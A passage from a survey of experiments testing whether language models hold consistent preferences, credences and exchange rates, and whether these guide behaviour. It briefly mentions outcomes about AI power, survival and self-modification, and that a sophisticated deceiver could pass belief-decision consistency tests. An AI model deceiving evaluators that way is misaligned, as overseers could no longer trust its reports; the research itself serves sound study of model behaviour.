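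The rankings in a mixture also needn't represent different sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking of the 50 cities by population placed Denver 41st, but two other rankings, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, placed it third. Chawla and colleagues attribute such results to confusion about particular facts. Confusion could also explain some mixed results for moral choices, for instance if a language model is confused about what an option involves.

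Wasson and colleagues found less support for mixtures, which fitted only 13 of their 60 sets, while a majority ranking fitted 36. But their mixture is a stricter standard because it allows no errors, whereas a majority ranking may be wrong up to half the time for each pair. If a language model always picks X over Y and Y over Z, every ranking in the mixture must put X above Z, so picking X over Z only 97 per cent of the time is enough to reject the mixture. Birnbaum raised the same objection to using mixtures without errors to model people's choices.

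It is also unclear what would select a ranking at random. When a language model answers with its first token, it computes the probabilities in a fixed way from the prompt, and the only random step is the choice of token. A mixture of rankings can still summarise those probabilities, but no earlier random step could have selected one ranking. A model that reasons first does have such a step, since its reasoning varies at random from one run to the next. Chawla and colleagues suggest studying the written reasoning to check whether the rankings are real. One could group the runs by the reasons in the text and see whether each group follows its own ranking.

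### The same choice in a different task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task rather than just the wording of the question. They told each of five language models that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had to choose between two options to complete the piece. A fifth version contained only the question. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and made over 1.2 million choices in all.

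In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including which had better "vibes" and which had a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons. Rewording did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150.

The second experiment used 50 outcomes involving money, human lives, animals, world events, and the power and survival of AI systems. The researchers fitted separate utilities for each task and set the utility of "no change" to zero. The rankings of all 50 outcomes were very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but on average 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Rankings within a category were less stable. For outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two least similar tasks averaged 0.71 and was only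 0.42 for Qwen3.

Exchange rates varied more. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one utility by the other in every task and compared the highest ratio with the lowest. The highest was 2.47 times the lowest for a typical pair, and more than 38 times for one pair in 20. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of about 1.9. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three tasks.

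Some of this variation is probably estimation error. The five estimates would differ even if nothing changed between tasks, and a ratio can become huge when the utility in its denominator is close to zero. The exchange rates also assume that choice rates measure strength of preference. They may not, since an agent could choose $10.01 over $10 every time while preferring it only slightly.

A task is not purely a frame either, because a choice that suits a Reddit post may not suit a school essay. The language model might be predicting what such a text would contain, or what the user expects. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations from a change in preferences. Whatever the explanation, an exchange rate estimated from one task is a poor guide to choices in another. So is a rate estimated from the bare question, which the researchers found to be one of the more unusual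 versions rather than an average of the others.

### Asking for prices

Researchers can ask a language model for amounts of money instead of inferring strength of preference from choice rates. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) did this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They told the models what a person wanted from a flight, a flat or a hotel room, then asked two kinds of question: how much she would pay for a single item, and how much the price of a second offer would have to change to make her indifferent between it and the first.

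For example, suppose a language model answers that she would pay up to $400 for flight X and $340 for flight Y. If X costs $350 and Y costs $320, she gains $50 from X and $20 from Y. Y would therefore have to be $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model's average answer to the direct question is that Y must be $10 cheaper, no single value for each flight can reproduce both results. (This assumes that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price.)

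Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and looked for the item values that best fitted the average answers. They tested nine combinations of product and personal description. In all nine, they rejected the hypothesis that a single set of values explained the answers from five of the language models. For Qwen 3.6 27B, they rejected it in four. The typical error was between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and flats, and between 19 and 45 per cent for hotels.

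The two kinds of question gave significantly different values in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the language model. They clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2 to 13 per cent. So the judgements are much more reliable about which offer is better than about how much better it is. They concern someone else's preferences, so they are not evidence of the language model's own preferences. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and the study has no human participants to compare with.

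### One ranking can predict well and still be wrong

These results are consistent with the 92 per cent accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues found, and the following invented data show why. An investigator uses a plain question to ask a language model to choose between two outcomes, 200 times for each pair of six outcomes. Outcome F is that nothing changes. Each number is the percentage of times the model picks the outcome in the row over the one in the column.

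| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| B | | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | | | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D | | | | 70 | 84 |
| E | | | | | 70 |

To test predictive accuracy, she leaves out one pair at a time, fits Luce's model to the other 14 pairs and predicts which outcome in the omitted pair the language model picks more often. Both outcomes are compared with the same four others, so the fitted utility is higher for the one picked more often in those comparisons. The predictions are right for 14 of the 15 pairs (93 per cent), and the only error is predicting A over C.

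The language model's choices are not ordinally consistent, even though one ranking predicts 93 per cent of the hidden pairs. The model usually picks A over B (a rate of 0.8), B over C (0.7), and C over A (0.7). These rates add up to 2.2, which is about 3.7 standard errors above 2, the maximum for any mixture of rankings. Neither that one ranking nor any mixture of rankings could therefore have produced the data.

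A further standard is that the exchange rates between outcomes should be stable. The choices among D, E and F fit Luce's model with utilities of about 1.69 for D, 0.85 for E and 0 for F, so D is worth twice as much as E. Suppose the investigator asks the same questions as part of a news article, and only three rates change. The language model now picks D over E 84 per cent of the time, E over F 60 per cent, and D over F 88 per cent. It still favours the same outcome in every pair, so the ranking predicts as well as before. But the utilities are now about 2.03 for D and 0.41 for E, which makes D worth five times as much as E.

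The first standard is enough to predict which outcome a language model will pick, but stating how many lives the model would trade for a million dollars requires stable exchange rates.

### Which description fits best?

The noisy single-utility model is a good first approximation when outcomes are far apart. It explains why rankings of 50 outcomes barely change between tasks. It fails for many choices between closer outcomes, and letting the noise differ between outcomes helps only when there is no majority cycle. Adding a term for position, as Buchanan and Foster do, is an easy improvement that may remove some cycles.

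A mixture of orderings predicts some held-out pairs better than a single ranking does, and it suits language models that sample their reasoning before they answer. It still leaves violations unexplained, and it may be averaging over the model's factual mistakes. A fair comparison would allow for random errors and position bias in both the mixture and the single ranking, then test them on the same held-out pairs.

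The results from different tasks favour a separate ranking for each context, but separate rankings can fit almost any data. With one outcome fixed at zero, separate mean utilities for 50 outcomes in five tasks require 245 free numbers instead of 49. Each language model made 122,500 choices in that experiment, so under the Bayesian information criterion the 196 extra numbers are justified only if they raise the log-likelihood by more than about 1,150. Trhlik and colleagues have released the choices, so anyone can check whether the improvement is that large.

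Predicting choices in a new task would be stronger evidence. At least one regularity in the data could help. Compared with their average across tasks, all five language models favoured countries in the Global South more in video scripts and countries in the Global North more in the plain question, on matters of taste. An investigator could use this pattern to predict a sixth model's rankings before testing it.

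Incomplete preferences are hard to assess because most of these studies forced a choice, which can't distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the options. This weakens Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation of the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign of completeness. In the experiment on countries, the language model gave different answers in about a fifth of the trials when the order was reversed. Some of these trials could involve pairs that the model cannot rank, but they could equally involve ties or near-ties.

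None of the six papers compares threshold or binned utilities with the other descriptions in its main results. If a language model ranks very different outcomes reliably but chooses between similar ones by position, these coarse utilities would explain it. Exact utilities with a constant bias towards one position would also explain it, so that pattern alone doesn't show whether the utilities are coarse or exact.

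### A test for coarse utility

The investigator can start with three sums of money, say $100, $110 and $120, and something that is hard to price, such as a concert ticket. She first checks that the language model always picks the larger sum. She then asks it to choose between each sum and the ticket, presenting each pair in both orders and allowing "no preference" as an answer. If she has to force a choice, she should count a pair as tied when the model picks the same position in both orders, since most of Buchanan and Foster's models did so when the two portfolios were identical.

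- Exact utilities with random errors predict that the rate of picking the money over the ticket rises with each increase, even if only slightly.
- Bins predict that the ticket ties with at most one of the three sums, because the model prefers each larger sum and so must place the sums in three different bins.
- A constant threshold predicts that the ticket ties with at most two of them. The $100 and $120 sums must be at least two thresholds apart, and no single value can lie within one threshold of both.
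- Incomplete preferences allow the ticket to tie with all three.

A language model might pick $110 over $100 by comparing the numbers, without using any stored utility. Alice, the shopper in Bjorndahl and colleagues' example, can likewise tell apart prices that make no difference to her preferences. To avoid this problem, the investigator can have the model choose between the ticket and a sum of money, rather than between two sums. She varies the sum over a wide range, repeats this with a slightly better ticket, and plots how often the model takes the money.

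With exact utilities and random errors, the rate rises smoothly, and improving the ticket shifts the whole curve slightly. With a threshold, the curve has a flat stretch of ties around the ticket's value, which shifts in the same way. With bins, the curve has steps at fixed sums, and improving the ticket either leaves the steps in place or moves the tied stretch to the next bin. The investigator should locate the steps with a few goods, check that they occur at the same sums for new goods, and repeat the test in at least one other task.

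## Checking whether a language model acts on the beliefs and desires assigned to it

Even if a fitted model predicts nearly all of a language model's choices, the language model may not want anything, because accurate predictions require only that its answers to "A or B?" follow a regular pattern. If it does desire A, that desire should also affect what it does when nobody asks it to choose, and if it believes something, its decisions should depend on that belief.

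### Three explanations of the same choices

Suppose a language model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time. Under the logit model, this could be because A's utility is 0.85 higher than B's and the language model tends to pick the better option. But it would make the same choices if B's utility were 0.85 higher and it tended to pick the worse option. It might also value A and B equally but have a habit of answering "A" 70 per cent of the time, which would correspond to the default probabilities in Ortega and Braun's model.

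Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent by a reward, which assigns a value to each outcome, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. A planner that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward. A planner that ignores the reward and follows a fixed list of habits can also behave the same way.

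We can't identify the right description just by choosing the simplest one. Two minus signs turn the maximiser into the minimiser, so the shortest computer programs for the two descriptions have almost the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the description most people would accept, in which a person has certain desires and makes certain mistakes in pursuing them, is probably more complicated than these odd alternatives, because it has to specify which acts are mistakes.

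Watching the agent for longer won't distinguish the maximiser from the minimiser, because they behave identically in every possible situation. The investigator has to assume something about the agent, such as that it usually picks what it likes. She can defend that assumption for people because their minds resemble her own, but she has less reason to make it about a language model.

New situations are more useful for detecting a habit limited to one kind of question. An agent that desires A should work harder when the work leads to A, but a habit of answering "A" need not affect anything else the agent does. Behavioural checks can therefore give evidence that a language model has more than a habit of answering, even if they can't show whether it likes or dislikes what it picks.

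### Credences and utilities for inconsistent agents

An investigator checking whether a language model acts on its beliefs and desires first has to know whether an agent that chooses inconsistently can have beliefs and desires. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage assign utilities only to agents that satisfy all their axioms, and no language model does.

*A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (Elliott 2017) applies axioms only to an agent's preferences over outcomes and simple gambles with two outcomes. It builds on a method the philosopher Frank Ramsey devised in the 1920s. Suppose someone doesn't care whether she gets the better of two prizes if P is true and the worse one if P is false, or the other way round. Her credence in P must then be one half. An outcome she finds exactly as good as this gamble has a utility halfway between those of the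 two prizes, and repeating the procedure gives a scale of utilities.

The investigator can then use the scale to measure other credences. Suppose the prizes are worth 10 and 0, and the agent values a gamble on rain as much as an outcome worth 7. Her credence in rain is then 0.7, provided that her credences in rain and no rain add up to 1. If she values a gamble with the same prizes on "rain and wind" at 8, her credence in that is 0.8. These credences break the laws of probability, because it can't be rainy and windy without being rainy, but Elliott's theorem allows them. The theorem also allows her to be less than certain of a mathematical truth and to fail to maximise expected utility when she faces more complicated options.

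The theorem still makes several demands.

- Her preferences among the outcomes and simple gambles must satisfy the axioms. In Elliott's view, an agent with cyclic preferences among some outcomes may have no utilities for them at all.
- She must value these gambles by their expected utility, with no further liking or dislike of risk.
- She must believe that each prize implies the condition for winning it. For example, the prize in a bet on rain might be "an umbrella on a rainy day" instead of "an umbrella", so that its value doesn't depend on whether she wins.
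- The investigator must know in advance which propositions she has credences about. The theorem determines only how strong those credences are.

The theorem also assumes that the agent assigns the same utility to descriptions she believes equivalent. Elliott admits that framing effects may be a problem for this assumption. For example, people chose differently between cancer treatments when they were given survival rates rather than death rates. A language model whose answers change with the wording raises the same problem. The investigator can keep to one wording, but then learns about the model's credences and utilities only under that wording.

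*Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (Neth, 2023) starts from comparisons of probability. An agent considers rain and sunshine equally likely if it is indifferent between betting on one and betting on the other. If these are the only possibilities, its credence in each is 0.5. For a finer measurement, the investigator could offer the agent a choice between a bet on rain and a bet on which of 100 numbered balls will be drawn. If it would rather bet on rain than on the first 30 numbers, but on the first 31 numbers than on rain, its credence in rain is between 0.30 and 0.31.

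Only the preferences that reveal these comparisons have to be well behaved. Someone may have cyclic preferences over complicated options and still have exact credences, so we can advise people whose preferences are mistaken. In Neth's example, someone has credences of 0.2 in rain, 0.7 in sunshine and 0.1 in meeting umbrella muggers. Given her utilities, taking an umbrella has an expected utility of −1.5 and leaving it at home has −1, so if she prefers to take it, she should change her mind. A theorem that applies only to people who already maximise expected utility would assign her no credences, so we could not use it to advise her.

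Both theories undermine the inference that a language model has no beliefs or desires because its choices are inconsistent, but neither establishes that it has any. Elliott separates the claim that an agent can be described as following a rule from the claim that it really follows the rule, and the second claim needs its own evidence. The theorem doesn't remove Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the credences and utilities are unique only relative to an assumed rule.

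### Does a preferred outcome work as an incentive?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models would write better when success led to an outcome they preferred. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and adopting various policies. The 28 sets of utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and each set predicted at least 88.9 per cent.

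The researchers then told each language model that it was entering a competition. If its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. The tasks were essays, abstracts of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared the pieces in pairs without seeing which outcome had been on offer, and judged every pair in both orders.

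| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Clear effects in the predicted direction, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Appeal to do well or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference across the 8,400 pairs of prompts. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any average effect is probably small. The appeal shows that the language models could do better and that the judges could detect the improvement. It also changed the texts measurably, for example by adding about 66 words to the average incident report.

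Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that preferences motivate a language model in other settings. Their experiment supports this well, but the strength of an incentive depends on the model's credences as well as its utilities. Suppose one outcome has a utility 8 units higher than another, extra effort raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and the model has a credence of 0.01 that the sponsor exists. The better outcome then adds 8 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.004 units to the value of trying harder. Even an agent with strong desires would ignore an incentive that weak.

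The sponsor did make some difference to the language models' work, though. When success would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work from a competition that had no sponsor, even after the researchers removed refusals. Training against harmful requests might explain this even if the models had no desire to prevent the harm.

Coarse desires could also explain both results. A language model might sort causes into good and harmful ones and work equally hard for every good cause, even though it ranks them when asked. Saving lives in one country and saving lives in another would both count as good. Zhou and Ackerman could test this by offering each language model outcomes from its own ranking that range from good to harmful. The quality of its work should drop suddenly somewhere along the ranking if its desires are coarse, and decline gradually if they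 are exact.

Preferences may also affect some kinds of behaviour but not others. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier experiment by Slama and colleagues in which language models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advice about donations is a choice between outcomes, so it is a much easier test to pass than task performance.

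### Principles and particular choices

A language model that endorses a principle should follow it in particular cases. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tested this in *Alignment Revisited* with 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases and several concrete versions. For each question, they measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often its concrete choices followed it. The difference averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to an average of 84 per cent of the general questions, though it did choose in concrete cases.

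Some of the difference could be due to chance. If an agent followed a principle half the time on both kinds of question and answered ten of each, the two measured rates would still differ by about 0.18 on average.

A model can also respond differently to two cases without being inconsistent. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to make a car swerve into one person to avoid five. It refused to make the car swerve when it would hit two people instead of one. Gu and colleagues count this refusal as a departure from the model's principle, but someone may be willing to sacrifice one person to save five without being willing to sacrifice two.

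Another of their examples is better evidence that irrelevant features affect choices. They told GPT-4.1 that it was Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, and asked whether he preferred an average-looking woman with a higher income or a very attractive woman with a lower income. It picked the attractive woman. When they changed Peter to Kate and made the two potential partners men, it picked the man with the higher income. It explained that Kate might value compatibility and stability. It did not mention her sex, which was what had changed. A language model's explanation of a choice is therefore weak evidence of what caused it. But the general question had asked what people prioritise when they look for a partner, so these answers may reflect the model's beliefs about men and women rather than its own preferences.

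### Do stated probabilities agree with decisions?

Testing whether an agent's decisions match its beliefs usually requires knowing what the agent wants. If a doctor thinks a disease is 30 per cent likely and treats it anyway, she may doubt her own estimate, or she may consider a missed case much worse than an unnecessary treatment. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests that work without knowing the agent's utilities.

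In the first, the stated probability should include everything the agent knows about the patient's condition that affects its decision. Suppose a language model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of having a disease and diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If 18 of those 40 have it (45 per cent), but only 12 of the other 60 do (20 per cent), the decisions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out. No utility function could explain this difference if the value of a diagnosis depends only on whether the patient is ill.

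The second test is whether decisions change in a consistent direction as the stated probability of illness rises. It must be possible to score the decisions by how much more valuable each would be if the patient were ill than if the patient were healthy, so that the average score never falls as the probability rises.

Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, and babies with a fever or persistent crying. For 200 cases of each kind, they asked the model for a probability in one session and a decision in another, five times each. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

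All 16 combinations of language model and condition failed the first test. To see how much information the probabilities left out, the researchers predicted the patients' real conditions from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and 5 or 6 per cent for each of the other models, though for two of those the confidence interval included zero. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with decisions that never moved in the wrong direction, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

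The probabilities are therefore useful but incomplete summaries of what guides the decisions. Part of the gap could arise because the model's estimate varies slightly between sessions. If the estimate behind the decision happens to be more accurate, the decision will contain information about the patient that the probability from the other session lacks, even though nothing was concealed in either session.

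Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also remains. A language model that diagnosed the disease only in patients it considered healthy could pass both tests, because some utility function rewards wrong diagnoses. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

They also checked whether the stated probabilities agreed with each other. An agent's credence that a patient is ill should equal the average of its credences given each value of some further fact, such as the patient's age group, weighted by how likely it considers each value. The language models usually departed from this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the real frequencies did, and those that did well on the tests of decisions did not always do well on this one. Elliott's theorem allows for agents like these, whose credences break the laws of probability but still help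 to guide what they do.

### Does confidence cause the behaviour?

A belief can accompany a decision without explaining it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to change a language model's confidence directly.

They first asked four language models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They measured confidence in two ways. The first used the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, adjusted to match how often such answers were right. The second was to ask the model how sure it was. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

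GPT-4o declined 56.6 per cent of the time. A rise of 10 percentage points in the confidence it had shown when it had to answer lowered its chance of declining by about 12 points. It was equally likely to answer or decline when that confidence was about 77 per cent. The question's difficulty and subject matter were much weaker predictors of whether it declined.

For the causal test, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal workings are public. They measured the difference between its internal activity on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it wasn't, then added that difference to its activity on new questions or subtracted it. The model declined to answer 66.5 per cent of questions at the strongest setting for low confidence and 7.0 per cent at the strongest setting for high confidence.

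This is a large effect, but the researchers defined confidence in this experiment as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, measured while declining was an option. Adding the difference may therefore have pushed Gemma towards or away from declining directly, without changing how likely it considered its answer to be right. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to answering. We can't tell from that figure whether Gemma's confidence in its answer changed, because Gemma gives its most probable response, so making it less likely to decline is almost the same as making it decline less often. A stricter test would take the internal difference from the first round, when declining wasn't possible, and add it in the second.

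The researchers also told the language models to decline whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 per cent. Both the threshold and the confidence measured earlier affected how often the models declined. But with a measured confidence of 80 per cent, GPT-4o declined half the time when the threshold was only about 46 per cent. It may treat errors as worse than the instruction implies, or it may act on a lower confidence than the researchers measured, and these results alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

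### Coarse beliefs or coarse reports?

Language models usually report their confidence in round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible ratings, and its three most common ratings made up at least 78 per cent of the total. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68.4 per cent of the questions, but answered only 79 per cent of those correctly.

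These reports look like the coarse credences described earlier, but the language models may have finer beliefs that they express in round numbers. Changing the scale helps separate the two explanations. On a scale from 0 to 20, each step equals 5 points on the original scale. A language model that stored its beliefs in steps of 5 per cent would therefore use every number from 0 to 20. It would convert 90 to 18 and 95 to 19, neither of which is a multiple of five.

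Dai and Wang gave two open-weight models the general-knowledge questions and measured what share of the five most likely tokens' total probability was on multiples of five.

| | Multiples of five as a share of the scale | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale from 0 to 100 | 21% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Scale from 0 to 20 | 24% | 67.3% | 69.8% |

Both models still strongly favoured multiples of five on the shorter scale, where these stood for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. On the longer scale, Qwen3-235B had answered "95" to 49.5 per cent of the questions. If it had simply converted its answers to the shorter scale, about half would have been "19", so at most about half could have been multiples of five. Multiples of five actually received 69.8 per cent of the token probability, which is well above half, though comparing token probabilities with answers is rough. The models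 seem to favour certain numerals, whatever degree of confidence they represent.

Tests with unusual scales confirm this. On a scale from 3 to 38, where only seven of the 36 numbers are multiples of five, each of the six language models still chose multiples of five at least 58 per cent of the time. The models also gave numbers well outside the scale in up to 21 per cent of answers.

Shortening the confidence scale from 101 numbers to 21 also improved the reports. In all seven language models that Dai and Wang compared on the two scales, confidence on the shorter one distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, relative to the model's accuracy. Reports on the longer scale must therefore have left out information that the language models had. Kumaran and colleagues found the same by examining Gemma's internal activity. The activity just before Gemma answered predicted both its stated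 confidence and the probability of its answer, and it contained information about each measure that the other measure lacked. They call both measures "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation".

Coarse reports might also explain part of the failure that Yamin and colleagues found. If a language model reports 65 per cent for two patients but acts on its real credences of 62 and 68 per cent, its decisions will contain information that its reports leave out.

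None of this rules out coarse beliefs at the moment of decision, because a language model might have detailed information and use only a rounded version of it. To test for this, the investigator should look at the model's decisions and never ask it for a number. She could offer a bet that pays 10 if it rains, at several prices, and strengthen the evidence for rain in small steps without stating a probability. At each price, she would record how strong the evidence has to be before the model accepts. The table compares an agent that uses exact credences with the five-level agent described earlier.

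| Price of the bet | Credence at which an exact agent starts to accept | Credence at which the five-level agent starts to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.625 |
| 6.5 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.875 |

The exact agent requires slightly stronger evidence each time the price rises. The five-level agent requires the same evidence at every price between 5 and 7.5, and much stronger evidence just above 7.5. Random errors would blur this jump, so she would need to repeat each offer many times.

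A language model that rounds prices instead of beliefs would also produce jumps. To distinguish the two, the investigator can double the prize to 20. The jumps will move from prices of 5 and 7.5 to 10 and 15 if the language model rounds its beliefs, but stay where they were if it rounds prices. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with thresholds comes close to this design, but they varied the threshold in steps of 10 points and could measure the language model's confidence only approximately, so they would have missed small steps in its beliefs.

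### Can a next-word predictor have beliefs and desires?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that the way language models work guarantees that their probabilities will be incoherent and their preferences intransitive, so a bettor or trader can exploit them. A language model picks the words most likely to come next, and those words need not describe the act that maximises expected utility.

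The three experts who ranked A, B and C differently show how this can happen. If a language model learned from three equally common authors with those rankings, it would predict A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of two thirds. If it always gave the more likely answer, its choices would form a cycle even though every author was consistent.

But if all the text came from one consistent author, a perfect predictor that always gave the most likely answer would reproduce that author's ranking. So inconsistency seems to depend on the training text as well as on next-word prediction. Developers also train language models by rewarding answers they like, which could make the models' choices more consistent or less. Goldstein's "never" is too strong, but the conclusion is very plausible for current language models, given the cycles researchers have found.

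Language models may have beliefs and desires even if they are all exploitable. People are exploitable too, and Elliott and Neth show how to assign credences to agents like them. Neth also argues that an agent unsure how it will react to new evidence can reasonably make a series of choices that guarantees a loss.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and whether these states lead to stable dispositions to act, as beliefs and desires should. They argue that the models do have such internal states, on each of the main philosophical theories of representation, but they found the evidence on the second question inconclusive.

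Recent experiments give more support to the claim that language models act on something like beliefs than to the claim that they act on the desires that choice experiments assign to them. A model's confidence predicts when it will decline to answer, and its stated probabilities partly agree with diagnoses. But the utilities fitted to a model's choices had no detectable effect on how well it wrote.

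Even if a language model has beliefs, they may not have to be coherent. Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that norms of coherence apply only to language models whose training aims at truth. A model trained only to continue text makes no mistake if it continues a flat-earther's blog by claiming that the earth is flat, then contradicts that claim in the next document. A model trained to give true answers, however, has made a mistake if it contradicts itself.

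Hofweber and colleagues also propose measuring a language model's credences by the probabilities it gives to its next token. This method is simple and avoids the rounding in stated confidence. But Kumaran and colleagues found that, in all four language models they tested, stated confidence helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after controlling for token probabilities. Token probabilities therefore can't be all that a language model acts on.

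### Model, character or conversation?

An investigator who assigns preferences to "the language model" could mean the trained program, the character a prompt tells it to play, or a single conversation, and these three can have different preferences.

Assigning a language model a role in the prompt changes both its choices and its performance. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, language models wrote better on average as "world-class" writers than as "skilled" ones. GPT-4.1 preferred looks when playing Peter and money when playing Kate. Choices made in a role are poor evidence of what the model would choose without one. Even with no explicit role, a chatbot normally answers as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, so utilities fitted to those answers describe that assistant.

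A language model can also be more consistent within one conversation than across several. Gu and colleagues asked their general and concrete questions in separate sessions because stating a principle often makes a language model more likely to follow it later in the same session. A trader could exploit this difference by making the three swaps of the simple money pump in three separate conversations. The model would make one trade it prefers in each conversation, so no single conversation would contain a cycle, but the account's owner would pay three fees.

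An investigator can test whether preferences belong to the program, to a character it plays or to a single conversation by changing the character and the conversation separately. Suppose a language model makes the same choice 95 per cent of the time when she opens a new conversation with the same character, but only 60 per cent of the time when she changes the character. Its preferences then belong mainly to the character, and predictions based on them will often fail when a user assigns it a different role. If its choices varied just as much between conversations with the same character, she could assign stable preferences only within a single conversation. If they hardly varied even between characters, she could reasonably assign the preferences to the program.

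Designers can influence whether a model acts on the beliefs and desires assigned to it. They can fix its character in the instructions that open every conversation, and store a short record of past trades that the model can read in later conversations. With that record, the model could refuse in the third conversation to pay for what it had given up in the first.
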